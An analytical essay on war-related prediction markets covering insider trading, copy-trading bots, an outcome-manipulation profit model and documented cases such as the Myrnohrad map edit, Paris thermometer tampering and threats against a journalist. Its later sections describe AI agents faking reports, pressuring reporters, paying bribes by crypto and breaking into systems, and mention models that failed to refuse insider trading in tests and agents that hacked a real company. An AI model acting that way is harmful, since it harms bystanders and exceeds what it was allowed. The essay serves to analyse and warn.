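Across the two easiest versions, the typical market ended with the winning share at almost $1. It ended at 73 cents in a harder version and at 50 cents, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others knew about what others knew. Those results come from 3,500 markets with mostly small, cheap models. Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest, the main change was that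 prices ended near 50 cents instead of strongly favoring the wrong outcome.

The experiment measures only skill, because the agents had permission to use everything they knew. A leaked raid date would be easier to trade on than most of these puzzles, since that one fact would nearly settle a contract. Hiding the trade may be harder. The earlier models kept their private facts out of their public comments for most of the game, but tended to reveal more in the third and sixth rounds, even when several rounds remained. Such poor planning would not help an insider who wanted to buy slowly over a week without moving the price.

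### Copying people who seem to know

An agent can trade on leaked intelligence without knowing it, by copying a suspected insider's bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found two bursts of trading in Polymarket's military markets, around the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, in which high-volume traders and bots took the same positions as suspected insiders who had bet first. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that in the hours before the June strikes, one suspected insider bet on American military action, and a bot and a large trader followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. The order of the bets is consistent with copying, though some of the later traders may have been reacting to the same news.

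A bot that copies an insider usually pays more per share, because the insider and the fastest followers take the cheapest ones. Suppose a new account buys "Yes" at 7 cents and a bot notices. The bot cannot tell whether the buyer has inside knowledge or is guessing. About half of the large military longshots in the Collective's first study won, so 50% is a reasonable estimate of this bet's chance of winning. The table calculates expected return as (q − p)/p, where q is the chance of winning and p is the price the bot pays, and ignores fees.

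| Price of a "Yes" share | Expected profit on $1,000 if the true chance is 95% | If it is 50% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents | $12,571 | $6,143 | $4,000 |
| 20 cents | $3,750 | $1,500 | $750 |
| 40 cents | $1,375 | $250 | −$125 |

At 40 cents, a follower who is right about the 50% chance can expect only 4% of the profit per dollar staked that was available at 7 cents. A follower who has overrated the account will lose money on average if the true chance is 35%. An insider who knows the strike is coming can still profit at that price.

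In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) used real money to measure how much more it costs to copy a trade than to make it first. In October their program watched Polymarket wallets with good records and copied some of their purchases, staking about $1 each time. The program paid more per share than the original wallet in thirteen of twenty copies, about the same in five and less in two. The median difference was one cent. In one trade, a wallet bought shares in a US–Iran ceasefire at 66 cents, and the program's copy went through 113 seconds later at 68 cents. That cut the profit on a winning share from 34 cents to 32. A two-cent rise matters more on a longshot, because when the price goes from 7 to 9 cents, the same money buys 22% fewer shares.

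The twenty copies lost $3.04 on stakes of $20.36. A larger simulated run of 283 copies made $44, but it would have lost money without one cryptocurrency bet that brought in $56. These tests are small, and Jia and Sun chose wallets for their past success rather than for signs of inside knowledge. The tests show that a program can copy bets within minutes, but they give little reason to think it will make much money that way.

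The average returns in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's second study seem to support this, since suspected insiders gained 132% and bots lost 1%. But the group picked the suspected insiders partly because they won, and the bots' figure is an average for bots in general, not the return on their copied bets. In hindsight, copying could have been profitable. A bot that bought every large military longshot at 35 cents, the highest price that counts as a longshot, and won 52% of the time would have earned 0.52/0.35 − 1, or about 49%. Bots may have lost money anyway because they paid much more than 35 cents for their copies, or because copying was a small part of what they did. The 52% win rate may not last either, and a bot that relied on it in a quieter year could lose heavily.

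Choosing whom to copy is difficult too. Chepkova notes that Van Dyke built up his position slowly and was not among the 152 military wallets that the Collective singled out, so a bot looking for the same pattern as the Collective would have missed the best-documented suspect. Better methods are arriving. Three new approaches to detecting informed trading appeared in April 2026 alone, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Such methods can help investigators find insiders and help traders decide whom to copy.

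### How copying makes a leak louder

Even unprofitable copying can do harm, because the followers' orders move the price further than the insider's did. The commander in the earlier example raised the estimated chance of an attack tonight from 5% to 34% after a sharp jump in the odds. An insider's small purchase might lift the price only from 7 to 9 cents. If a rise of that size is twice as common on the night of an attack as on other nights, the estimate should go up only to

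(0.05 × 2) ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 10%.

The sharp jump comes when followers push the price up further, say to 30 cents. The commander doesn't need to know how to identify insiders, because the bots have already done that and bet on the result.

This assumes that the bots choose well. If they copy every large longshot bet, the price will also jump on many nights when nothing happens, and an adversary will learn much less from a jump. The monitor that Wang and colleagues used also raised about 90 alerts a day about Iran, far too many for an air-defence crew to act on. An intelligence service could still go back to the public ledger and check which wallet bought first, how new it was and how much it staked. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, quotes a warning that it would be "naive to think foreign-intelligence agencies aren't monitoring these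 markets".

More capable agents would probably shorten the time between an insider's first purchase and a visible price jump. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that AI systems can make reactions to these markets faster and more alike, though it describes its strongest claims as speculative. The owner of a copying bot may not know that it is spreading a military secret, and an insider who wants to hide the trade cannot stop the bots from copying it. In Jia and Sun's live test, ten representative copies went through 46 to 188 seconds after the original purchase. Investigating a single suspicious wallet takes many months, according to Michelle Kendler-Kretsch, a research fellow at the Anti-Corruption Data Collective.

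## Could a bet pay someone to make a crisis worse?

Insiders and the bots that copy them bet on events that other people cause. A trader can also try to cause the event or fake the record that settles the bet. Economists call both outcome manipulation. Whether it is profitable depends on how many shares the trader can buy, how much the act raises the chance of winning the bet, what it would cost, and what risks the trader would face.

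### When the act pays

Suppose a trader holds N "Yes" shares, bought at an average price p. If the trader does nothing, the event has probability q₀. By acting, the trader can raise that to q₁. The act costs C. F is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by the sum the trader would pay to avoid it. Each winning share pays $1, so the holding is worth Nq₀ on average if the trader sits still and Nq₁ − C − F if the trader acts. Acting pays when

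N(q₁ − q₀) > C + F.

The purchase price is missing because the trader has already spent that money either way. It matters to someone who has no shares yet and plans both to buy them and to act. The whole plan makes money only if

N(q₁ − p) > C + F.

These two tests can give different answers. A large order drives the price up, so p usually ends up above q₀, which makes the second test harder to pass. Some traders would therefore lose money by buying shares in order to act, but would gain by acting if they already held the shares for another reason. If p is below q₀, the plan as a whole can make a profit even though the act itself loses money, so a sensible trader would buy the shares and not act.

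### A thin market and a deep one

For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening, with "Yes" shares starting at 10 cents, and a trader might be able to raise that chance to 60% by some act. If, for simplicity, the price rises by a cent each time the trader buys a fixed number of shares, the trader maximizes expected profit by buying until the next share costs 60 cents, because any share above that price costs more than it is worth. The average price paid is then 35 cents, halfway between 10 and 60.

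| | Thin market | Deep market |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that move the price by one cent | 200 | 20,000 |
| Shares bought by the time the price reaches 60 cents | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of the shares | $3,500 | $350,000 |
| Gain from acting once the shares are held, N(q₁ − q₀) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Gain from the whole plan, N(q₁ − p) | $2,500 | $250,000 |

The last two rows show how high C + F can go before the act, or the plan, stops paying. Suppose the act costs $1,000 and carries a 5% chance of a prison sentence that the trader would pay $1 million to avoid. F is then $50,000, and C + F is $51,000. A trader who made this calculation would not try the plan in the thin market. In the deep market, the plan has an expected profit of $199,000, but the trader still has a 40% chance of losing the $350,000 spent on shares. Van Dyke's alleged purchases show that markets this deep exist, at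 least for a patient buyer.

The size of the effect matters even more than the depth of the market. If each share bought raises the price by k, the best possible plan gains

(q₁ − q₀)² ÷ 2k

before costs, so halving the change in probability cuts the gain to a quarter. Someone who could make a war only one percentage point more likely would buy 20,000 shares in the deep market, at an average of 10.5 cents, and expect to make $100. It is hard to imagine a serious act that costs so little. But a trader who already holds a million shares gains $10,000 from the same one-point change. A stranger is therefore unlikely to buy into a large war in order to influence it slightly. An official with a big position and some say in the matter is more of a worry, and so is an agent with a big position and a set of social media accounts.

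### Why the other side of the bet seldom stops it

Each "Yes" share has a "No" share on the other side, and the holders of "No" shares want the act to fail. If the act raises the event's probability from q₀ to q₁, they together lose N(q₁ − q₀), which is what the "Yes" holder gains. Someone who held all the "No" shares in the deep market would lose $500,000 on average from the act, and could reasonably spend up to that much to prevent it.

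Usually no single "No" holder has enough at stake to pay for preventing the act. If 2,000 people hold 500 "No" shares each, the act costs each of them $250 on average. None of them would spend more than that on prevention, and all of them would rather someone else paid. They are also unlikely to know that there is anything to prevent, because the order book shows heavy buying but not the reason for it. Even if they knew, they could not guard a physical target such as an airfield. They have better prospects against a forged report, which anyone can expose with little effort.

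A "No" outcome isn't always good news. On a ceasefire contract, for example, "No" holders profit if the fighting continues.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company whose staff bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. Optimists buy "Yes" and then have a reason to help the project along, while pessimists buy "No" and have a reason to obstruct it. Each trader chooses how hard to push, and pushing harder is more burdensome. Much of the effort is wasted because people push in opposite directions, but the two sides' efforts generally don't cancel completely.

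In the version of the model with two equally cautious traders, their combined efforts make the event more likely whenever the price is below 50 cents. This is because a given effort multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone, which changes the probability most for a trader whose estimate is near 50%. If an optimist puts the chance at 20% and a pessimist puts it at 5%, the model gives a price of about 10 cents. An effort that raises the optimist's estimate from 20% to 21.6% would, if made against the event, lower the pessimist's only from 5% to 4.5%. In the model, the amount each trader will pay for a little more effort is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and the price. That gap is about 10 points for the optimist and 5 for the pessimist, so the optimist makes more effort.

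If that carried over to war markets, betting would make unlikely attacks somewhat more likely. The model assumes that both sides can act, at the same cost, and that everyone knows the others can. Office colleagues may meet those conditions, but the scattered "No" holders of a war contract don't, so I expect the two sides' efforts to cancel out even less in war markets than in the model.

Ottaviani and Sørensen mention an older model by Jean-Luc Vila in which traders cannot tell whether a manipulator is present, which is closer to the situation on Polymarket. Suspicion then gives some protection. Suppose traders see heavy buying and think there is a 30% chance that the buyer can raise the event's probability to 60%. A fair price for "Yes" is now

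(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 60) = 25 cents.

If the manipulator has to start buying at 25 cents instead of 10, the best plan in the deep market gains $122,500, about half as much as before. Bots that copy suspicious purchases have a similar effect, because they buy up the cheap shares. A manipulator who buys slowly enough to avoid notice avoids most of this effect.

### "Assassination Politics" and the Pentagon's market

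The idea that a bet could pay for violence is older than the markets that might make it practical. In 1995 and 1996 Jim Bell, an American crypto-anarchist, published the essay "Assassination Politics". He imagined an organisation that collected anonymous donations against named officials and paid the money to whoever correctly predicted the date of an official's death. The killer would be best placed to predict the date, and everyone else could claim to have taken part in a guessing game. Bell favoured this because he thought it would make governing too dangerous for anyone who abused power.

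Bell's prize comes from people who want the death and expect no money back. On an event market the prize comes from other traders, who hope to win, so it can't exceed what people who doubt the event will stake. A rich person could add to the prize by betting heavily against an event and hoping to lose. But this is a poor way to pay someone to cause the event, because any bystander can buy the cheap "Yes" shares and do nothing.

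In 2013 somebody opened a website called Assassination Market, with bitcoin bounties on Barack Obama, the central banker Ben Bernanke and Beatrice Ask, a former Swedish justice minister. All three are still alive. The site seemed abandoned by 2015, and somebody cashed out the deposits in 2018. One failed site is thin evidence, but it suggests that a standing offer of money does not easily outweigh the cost and danger of attacking a well-guarded person.

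The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market was very different, although its critics treated it as the same. Hanson, who worked on the project, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries. The team had wanted to cover the whole world but narrowed the plan because the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge what had happened in each country, charged too much.

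The sums were tiny. The project had $50,000 to subsidise trading across about a hundred basic markets, or roughly $500 each, and limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. A hundred testers with $100 each were to start trading on 1 September 2003, and the public was to join the following January.

On 28 July two senators complained that the Pentagon was going to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson calls this false, but the complaint stemmed from a faint sample screen in the background of the project's website. The company's president had added colourful examples to it, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. The defence secretary cancelled the programme the next morning. Lazarus credits Congress with the cancellation, perhaps because the Senate had already voted to cut off funding for the parent office over a separate surveillance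 project. Hanson says nobody from Congress asked before the cancellation whether the charge was true or whether the team could drop the offending parts.

### Hanson's defence, twenty years on

Hanson first answered the critics by saying that spies already pay for this sort of knowledge. He told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that intelligence is about "spending money in order to find out information about gruesome things". On this view, a terrorist who trades on a planned attack is taking a bribe to reveal it. That is a fair point if the authorities can read the price in time and the attack would have gone ahead anyway, but not if the bet is the reason for the attack.

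On that second case, Hanson argues that sabotage for profit has always been possible in the stock market but hardly ever happens. His blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* lists the few examples he could find. In 2002, a systems administrator at the broker PaineWebber planted destructive code in the firm's computers after betting that its shares would fall. In 2010, someone who had bet against a European company poisoned its chief executive, who survived. The police caught both, and the administrator also lost money. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 looked for people who had traded on foreknowledge and found none. The list leaves out the man who bombed Borussia Dortmund's team bus in 2017 after betting that the football club's shares would drop, but he also failed and went to prison.

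Hanson has suggested that such cases are rare because share prices move for many reasons, so a saboteur needs a series of attacks to be fairly sure of a profit. People in a position to carry out one attack can seldom carry out a series. An investor could hire several saboteurs, but each stranger they approach adds to the risk of being reported.

For somebody with $30,000 and the ability to bring about one specific event, an event market is a better place to bet than the stock market. The economist Kip Viscusi objected to terrorism markets because bettors might launch an attack in order to collect. Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007) gives the reply that ordinary financial markets would pay such people better. Those markets do hold more money, but an attack may barely move a share price, while an event contract on the attack goes to $1. Van Dyke's alleged profit was more than a hundred times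 what the same stake would have earned from a 9% rise in a share.

Hanson also wrote a paper, "Designing Real Terrorism Futures", about how one could run a market on attacks. According to Peter's (2005) summary in *Terrorism Futures*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, the paper argues that such a market could be useful even if it only separated one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million ones, because the authorities would then know which targets to protect. Hanson proposed reducing traders' anonymity to deal with people who might cause what they bet on, and hiding some prices so that attackers couldn't read them. Peter doubted that hiding prices would work, because the exchange would also have to hide from traders how their own deals had changed the credit they had left, and many would stop trading rather than put up with that.

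Hanson's defence therefore has several premises, and they have aged differently.

The Policy Analysis Market would have let a person bet perhaps $50, while Van Dyke allegedly staked almost 700 times that. Hanson argued that event markets attract too little money to make sabotage profitable. That is still true of most contracts, but not of the best-known ones during a war.

Whether investigators can trace a trader depends on the exchange. *Market Sabotage is Rare* recommends ensuring that investigators can subpoena trading records when they suspect a crime. Kalshi meets that condition, but the records on Polymarket's international platform don't name the traders. Prosecutors did identify Van Dyke, who had drawn attention to himself, but nobody has publicly identified the owners of most of the 152 wallets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective flagged. The public ledger also reveals prices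 instead of hiding them.

Hanson also assumed that the markets would cover broad trends, which individuals can hardly influence. That assumption still holds for contracts on regime change or a large invasion. It is doubtful for contracts on whether one country will strike another on a particular day, because a field commander might be able to change the timing. It is weakest for bets settled by a single map or news report. Hanson does expect a real risk of sabotage in markets on events that are far easier to influence than a company's value.

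### Designing the incentive away

The computer scientists Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, ask whether a forecasting system can avoid rewarding harm, using a market on terrorist attacks as their example. In their model, someone pays n experts for accurate forecasts but doesn't want any of them to gain by making things worse. They describe every payment rule of a standard type that achieves this. In the worst case, the safe rules cost on the order of n times as much as the unsafe ones, so with a hundred forecasters the bill could be about a hundred times larger.

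A commercial exchange has no principal to cover that cost. Losing traders pay the winners, so one side of every war contract gains if there is a war. The operator can limit how much anyone gains or refuse to list the contract, but no payout formula can remove the incentive while traders are only betting against each other.

Hanson has proposed limiting each trader's bets according to what that trader already stands to lose. If an employee would gain $200 worth of reputation from a project finishing on time, the company could let them hold a contract that pays $100 if it is late, because they would still be $100 better off if it finished on time. This might work inside a firm, but an exchange would have to know its customers' interests in every war they bet on and be sure that nobody had a second account.

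Blockchains could also help people who want to reward harm. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when a condition is met. In 2016 Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi warned of criminal smart contracts, which would pay for crimes automatically. Hanson observed that investors and saboteurs have trouble finding and trusting each other. Automatic payment removes part of the trust problem, because each side relies less on the other to deliver or pay. The program still needs a source of information on whether the event took place, and somebody may be able to corrupt that source or refuse to supply it.

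Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, extend the warning to AI agents. They argue that an agent with a blockchain account can hold money under a pseudonym and pay people without going through a bank, and that nobody can freeze its funds or reverse its payments. The last claim is too strong for the digital dollars that many traders use, because the companies that issue them can freeze them, but it is closer to the truth for bitcoin. They base their argument on the properties of the technology and report no case of an agent paying for violence.

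### What an AI agent changes in the formula

An agent can greatly reduce C if the act consists of words, pictures or code. A false report that takes a person hours to write might take an agent a minute. The agent can also search hundreds of contracts for the ones where a small act would matter most.

It can try more often, too. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, fifty of them succeed at least once with probability

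1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts would do worse than this, since people grow suspicious after the first few fakes. The chance of getting caught also grows with each attempt, so a 1% risk each time becomes about 40% over fifty attempts. Even so, this is the change that most weakens Hanson's explanation of why sabotage is rare. He thought that hardly anyone could carry out a long series of attacks, but an agent can do so when the attacks need only a computer.

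F stays the same for an owner who orders the act, though the owner may believe that using an agent makes punishment less likely. If the owner doesn't know about the act, F doesn't affect the decision. An agent with nobody in charge has only its money and computing resources to lose. A well-trained model may refuse however profitable the act would be, which has the same effect as an extremely high F, but the simulated insider-trading tests showed that training doesn't reliably make models refuse.

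These changes reverse the answer in the thin market from the table. The person who faced C + F of $51,000 had no reason to act for a gain of $2,500. Suppose an agent with nobody in charge can do the same thing for $20, and its worst risk is a 10% chance that the exchange withholds an expected payout of $6,000. Its C + F is $620, so its expected profit is $1,880. If it could find a hundred such markets, it would expect to make $188,000, nearly as much as the person in the deep market. A hundred is probably far too many, because few events will go from 10% to 60% likely because of something an agent can do online. But the calculation shows that agents add most to the danger in small markets, which human saboteurs have little reason to look at and exchanges have little reason to watch closely.

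An agent would still have to hire someone to damage a pipeline or shoot at a patrol, and that person could go to prison. If they face the same $50,000 expected penalty as before, they will want at least $50,000 for the job. Although punishment doesn't deter the agent, it has to pay for that person's risk, unless the person doesn't understand what the job is for. Physical acts therefore remain unprofitable in thin markets, whether a person or an agent plans them.

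An agent also can't make other people bet more. It pays the same rising prices as anyone else, and if several agents spot the same opportunity, they bid against each other for the cheap shares. In the long run, though, agents could make markets deeper. Trading bots that offer to buy and sell all day add shares to the order book, so a market full of honest agents would let someone who can influence the event make more money from it.

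## Has anyone changed an event, or its record, to win a bet?

People have fixed sports matches to win bets for well over a century. On event markets, most evidence of cheating so far concerns the records that settle bets, which are usually easier to change than the events themselves.

### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an online map of the fighting in Ukraine and revises it through the day. Polymarket has used this map to settle contracts on whether Russia would take particular towns. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly a hundred open contracts on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

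One of them covered whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November. According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, the contract depended on a single road junction, so a small change to the map was enough to settle it. Shortly before the contract resolved, someone at the institute edited the map to show Russia holding the junction, although there was no sign of such an advance. Polymarket paid the "Yes" bettors, and the edit was gone by the next morning.

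Some of the winners made a return of 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. At that return, the shares cost about 0.3 cents each, and a $100 bet would have paid $33,100. The contract's total trading volume was $1.3 million, but the winners' profits were probably far smaller.

The time of the edit is uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) dates it to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, which began about half a day later. 404 Media may just have the wrong date, since 10:48 UTC on 16 November would fall within that night. Anyone trying to match the edit to suspicious purchases would need the correct time.

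The institute has admitted that the edit was unauthorised and apologised for it. On 18 November it removed a researcher's name from its website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired him. The motive for the edit is less clear. Nobody has published evidence that the researcher or anyone he knew held shares in the contract. A bet is still the most likely explanation, because it is hard to see why anyone without one would care about one junction for one night.

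Traders have also pointed to a railway in Kupiansk, which the institute's map showed under Russian control on 29 October, just before another contract resolved. Two rival maps showed no such advance. This is weak evidence of tampering, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front and people who lose bets are quick to suspect fraud.

The institute now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's version is final. It had never agreed to settle bets, and in January 2026 it revised its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) to bar people from relying on its maps for "speculative markets".

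### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

The other suspected change was to a weather station's readings. Polymarket offered daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris, and settled them with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station recorded sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C. On the second evening, the reading had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C when it rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). No other station in the area recorded the jump.

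One trader had bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C, and made a profit of $21,398. The stake and the profit imply a price of

119 ÷ (119 + 21,398) ≈ 0.55 cents a share.

Shares would naturally be that cheap once the afternoon temperature had peaked. The bet was twenty times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

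Météo-France, the national weather service, complained to the police about tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings" on one of its instruments as well as the data, which makes a software fault less likely. Traders guessed that somebody had used a hair dryer or a lighter. Police had not announced a suspect when these reports appeared in late April, so tampering is strongly suspected but unproven.

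People bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, more than twice the usual amount for each day. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport. The case also shows that a small bet can endanger people who have no part in it, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings. A meteorologist who reported the fault said that a wrong reading "can be dangerous".

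### The reporter and the missile

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile exploded in a wooded area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Nobody was hurt. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that the missile had struck open ground. Strangers soon began sending him polite messages asking him to write that the object was only a fragment of an intercepted missile.

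The strangers had bet on Polymarket about whether Iran would strike Israel on that date. The contract's rules counted a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil as "Yes", but excluded missiles and drones that were intercepted, even if the wreckage landed in Israel and caused damage. Fabian's description of a direct hit therefore favoured "Yes", while a correction mentioning an interceptor would have favoured "No". "No" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, as The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) explains. The wording of Fabian's minor news item had become some of the best evidence available to the token-holders who would vote on the outcome.

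*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how the pressure on Fabian grew. Someone circulated a fake screenshot that seemed to show him admitting that the missile had been intercepted. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim then sent Fabian messages counting down the minutes, claimed to know where he lived and who his relatives were, and wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you".

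Fabian went to the police and published the story, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved. Fabian said in KWIT's *People who had placed online bets on the war tried to get* that the police had identified the sender from his phone number. He told the Post that he had wondered whether to give in, since the detail "doesn't really matter", but had realised that the bettors would come back with more demands. In CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it*, he denies ever considering it. The first version is more worrying, and quite believable, because changing a line that hardly any reader cares about can seem a small favour, even when somebody has staked a fortune on it.

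Reports of the sum at stake differ enormously.

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | End of 10 March | About $200,000 at stake |
| The Washington Post | During the dispute, up to about 16 March | Another $7 million wagered |
| Fabian | 16 March | More than $14 million wagered |
| CTech | Later the same week | $23.1 million wagered |

Most of the increase came after the missile landed. Polymarket kept the contract open while people argued about the answer, and new bettors joined in, betting on how the token-holders would vote. A running total of bets never goes down, so later reports give larger figures. Fabian's figure for 16 March is twice the Post's. Timing cannot explain that gap, but counting both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade could.

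If only $200,000 was at stake when the day ended, Haim's group must have placed most of its supposed $900,000 during the dispute, unless he was exaggerating. People would then have bet heavily on a contested record and afterwards tried to change it with threats. By 16 March, two "Yes" traders stood to win $1.6 million and $1.3 million, and two "No" traders about $400,000 each.

### The team bus and the bought referee

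Changing the event itself usually takes more effort than changing its record. On 11 April 2017 Sergej Wenergold, a 28-year-old electrician, set off three bombs beside the Borussia Dortmund football team's bus as it left for a match, wounding one player and a police officer. Wenergold had bought put options on the club's shares, a bet that their price would fall. He left letters at the scene to make the attack look like the work of Islamists.

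A German court sentenced the man who bombed the Borussia Dortmund bus to 14 years in prison for 28 counts of attempted murder, as DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports. His lawyer said he had wanted only to cause panic. The judge found that he had expected people to die, according to Firstpost's *German man responsible for shrapnel bomb attack on Borussia Dortmund bus* (2018).

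Early reports after his arrest said he had bought €78,000 of options and could have made up to €3.9 million. At the trial, prosecutors said he had bought about €26,000 of options and hoped to make half a million euros, according to IOL's *German man sentenced to 14 years in jail for bomb attack* (2018). On the prosecutors' figures, he planned a mass killing for a possible profit about as large as some of the suspected insider wins on Polymarket. The shares fell only about 5% and soon recovered. Bank staff had already noticed his odd purchase and reported it, which helped the police find him.

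Match-fixing is much better documented. In August 2004 the German referee Robert Hoyzer awarded two dubious penalties against Hamburg and sent off one of its players in a cup match, which Hamburg lost 4–2 to a lower-division team. He was working for a betting ring, which paid him about €67,000 and gave him a television. A court sentenced him to prison the next year. In 2013 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that investigators had found more than 380 suspicious football matches in Europe. It said the fixers had made over €8 million from betting and paid over €2 million in bribes.

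Bets on small details of an event are the easiest to fix. In 2010 three Pakistani cricketers arranged to bowl no-balls (illegal deliveries) at particular moments in a match against England. Each no-ball gave England a single run, so it hardly affected the result. The man who paid for them was an undercover newspaper reporter who had no bet on the match, but the players still went to prison for agreeing to the scheme.

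A contract on which day a country will launch a strike is more like a bet on a no-ball in cricket, which one bowler can deliver on purpose, than a bet on who wins the match, because one officer might be able to change the timing. The comparison is imperfect because a referee can award a penalty alone, while a raid involves many people who would notice an odd delay. But investigators have looked for corrupt bets in football and cricket for decades, and people have bet large sums on war contracts for only a few years, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be in sport.

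### Trades before terrorist attacks

People have also claimed that terrorists or their friends profited in the stock market from attacks they knew were coming. In the days before 11 September 2001, traders bought unusually many put options on the parent companies of United and American Airlines, whose planes the hijackers used. The 9/11 Commission, which had access to the customers' names, found that one American institutional investor with no ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United options traded on 6 September. The same investor bought 115,000 American Airlines shares on 10 September, which it would have been unlikely to do if it expected an attack. The Commission traced much of that day's trading in American's options to a newsletter that had recommended them.

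The economist Allen Poteshman later compared the trading with years of earlier data and concluded that it was unusual enough to be consistent with foreknowledge. His result and the Commission's can both be right, because unusual trades can have innocent explanations, and the Commission knew who had made most of these trades and why. That is a good reason for caution about suspicious wallets whose owners are unknown.

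In December 2023 the law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts published *Trading on Terror?*, about trading in the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. They found a spike in short selling of an American-traded fund of Israeli shares on 2 October, and an increase in short positions in Israeli companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit if the price falls. Jackson and Mitts suggested that some traders may have known of the attack in advance.

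The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange rejected their analysis and found a large error. The draft put the gain on short positions in one bank, Leumi, at 3.2 billion shekels, but Israeli share prices are quoted in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel, so the correct figure was 32 million. The error did not affect the spike in short selling of the fund. However, American short-selling figures also include sales by dealers who don't yet hold the shares and are filling a customer's order to buy, so a spike doesn't necessarily mean that anyone expected prices to fall. The claim remains unproven without the traders' names.

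Even proof of foreknowledge would not show that anyone carried out the attack for the money.

### Has a bet caused a war, a strike or a killing?

Nobody has publicly shown that an event contract caused a war, a military strike or a killing. Van Dyke allegedly bet on a raid he had helped plan, but prosecutors do not accuse him of changing the plan to suit his bets. The map edit did not change where any troops were, and Iran had fired its missile before anyone threatened Fabian.

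People have long murdered for life insurance, which creates the same basic incentive as an event contract that pays out on a death. But these murderers usually know the victim and can reach them at home, which is rarely true of someone betting on the death of a general or a president.

A small effect on a military decision would also be very hard to detect. If an officer with a hidden bet argued for striking on Saturday instead of Sunday, colleagues would hear an ordinary military argument. The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that bets have started wars, but only a weak reason to doubt that a bet has changed the date of a raid.

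### What an agent could do from a computer

Pressuring a reporter is the act an AI agent could most easily carry out alone. People contacted Fabian only by email, social media, messaging app and phone. An agent could write such messages in fluent Hebrew, forge the screenshot and approach every reporter, ambulance service and town council that had described the explosion. If it had a wallet, it could also offer bribes. It might also be more convincing than the people who contacted Fabian. He noticed that a caller claiming to be a female lawyer sounded like a young man, a mistake that voice software could avoid.

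It would not always succeed. Fabian refused, and reporters who have read his story will recognise the next attempt more quickly. The police traced Haim through his phone number. An agent also needs phone numbers and accounts, which may lead back to its owner, if it has one.

Changing a digital record is also possible, but harder. An agent would need permission to edit the map or a way to break in. An agent employed to help update the map would already have access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems while taking a hacking test. Heating a thermometer requires someone at the airport, but an agent might instead attack the computers that transmit the reading.

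An agent could also target the token-holders who vote to settle disputes. Nine wallets hold more than half of the tokens used in these votes, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The wallets' owners are anonymous, so they are harder to threaten than a named reporter, but an agent could still publish false evidence online for them to read.

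An AI agent could not cause most events that matter in a war unless it recruited or deceived a person, or controlled a weapon. The exceptions are events that happen on computers, such as a cyberattack or a statement from an official account. If a contract covered one of these, an agent with enough hacking skill could cause the event directly.

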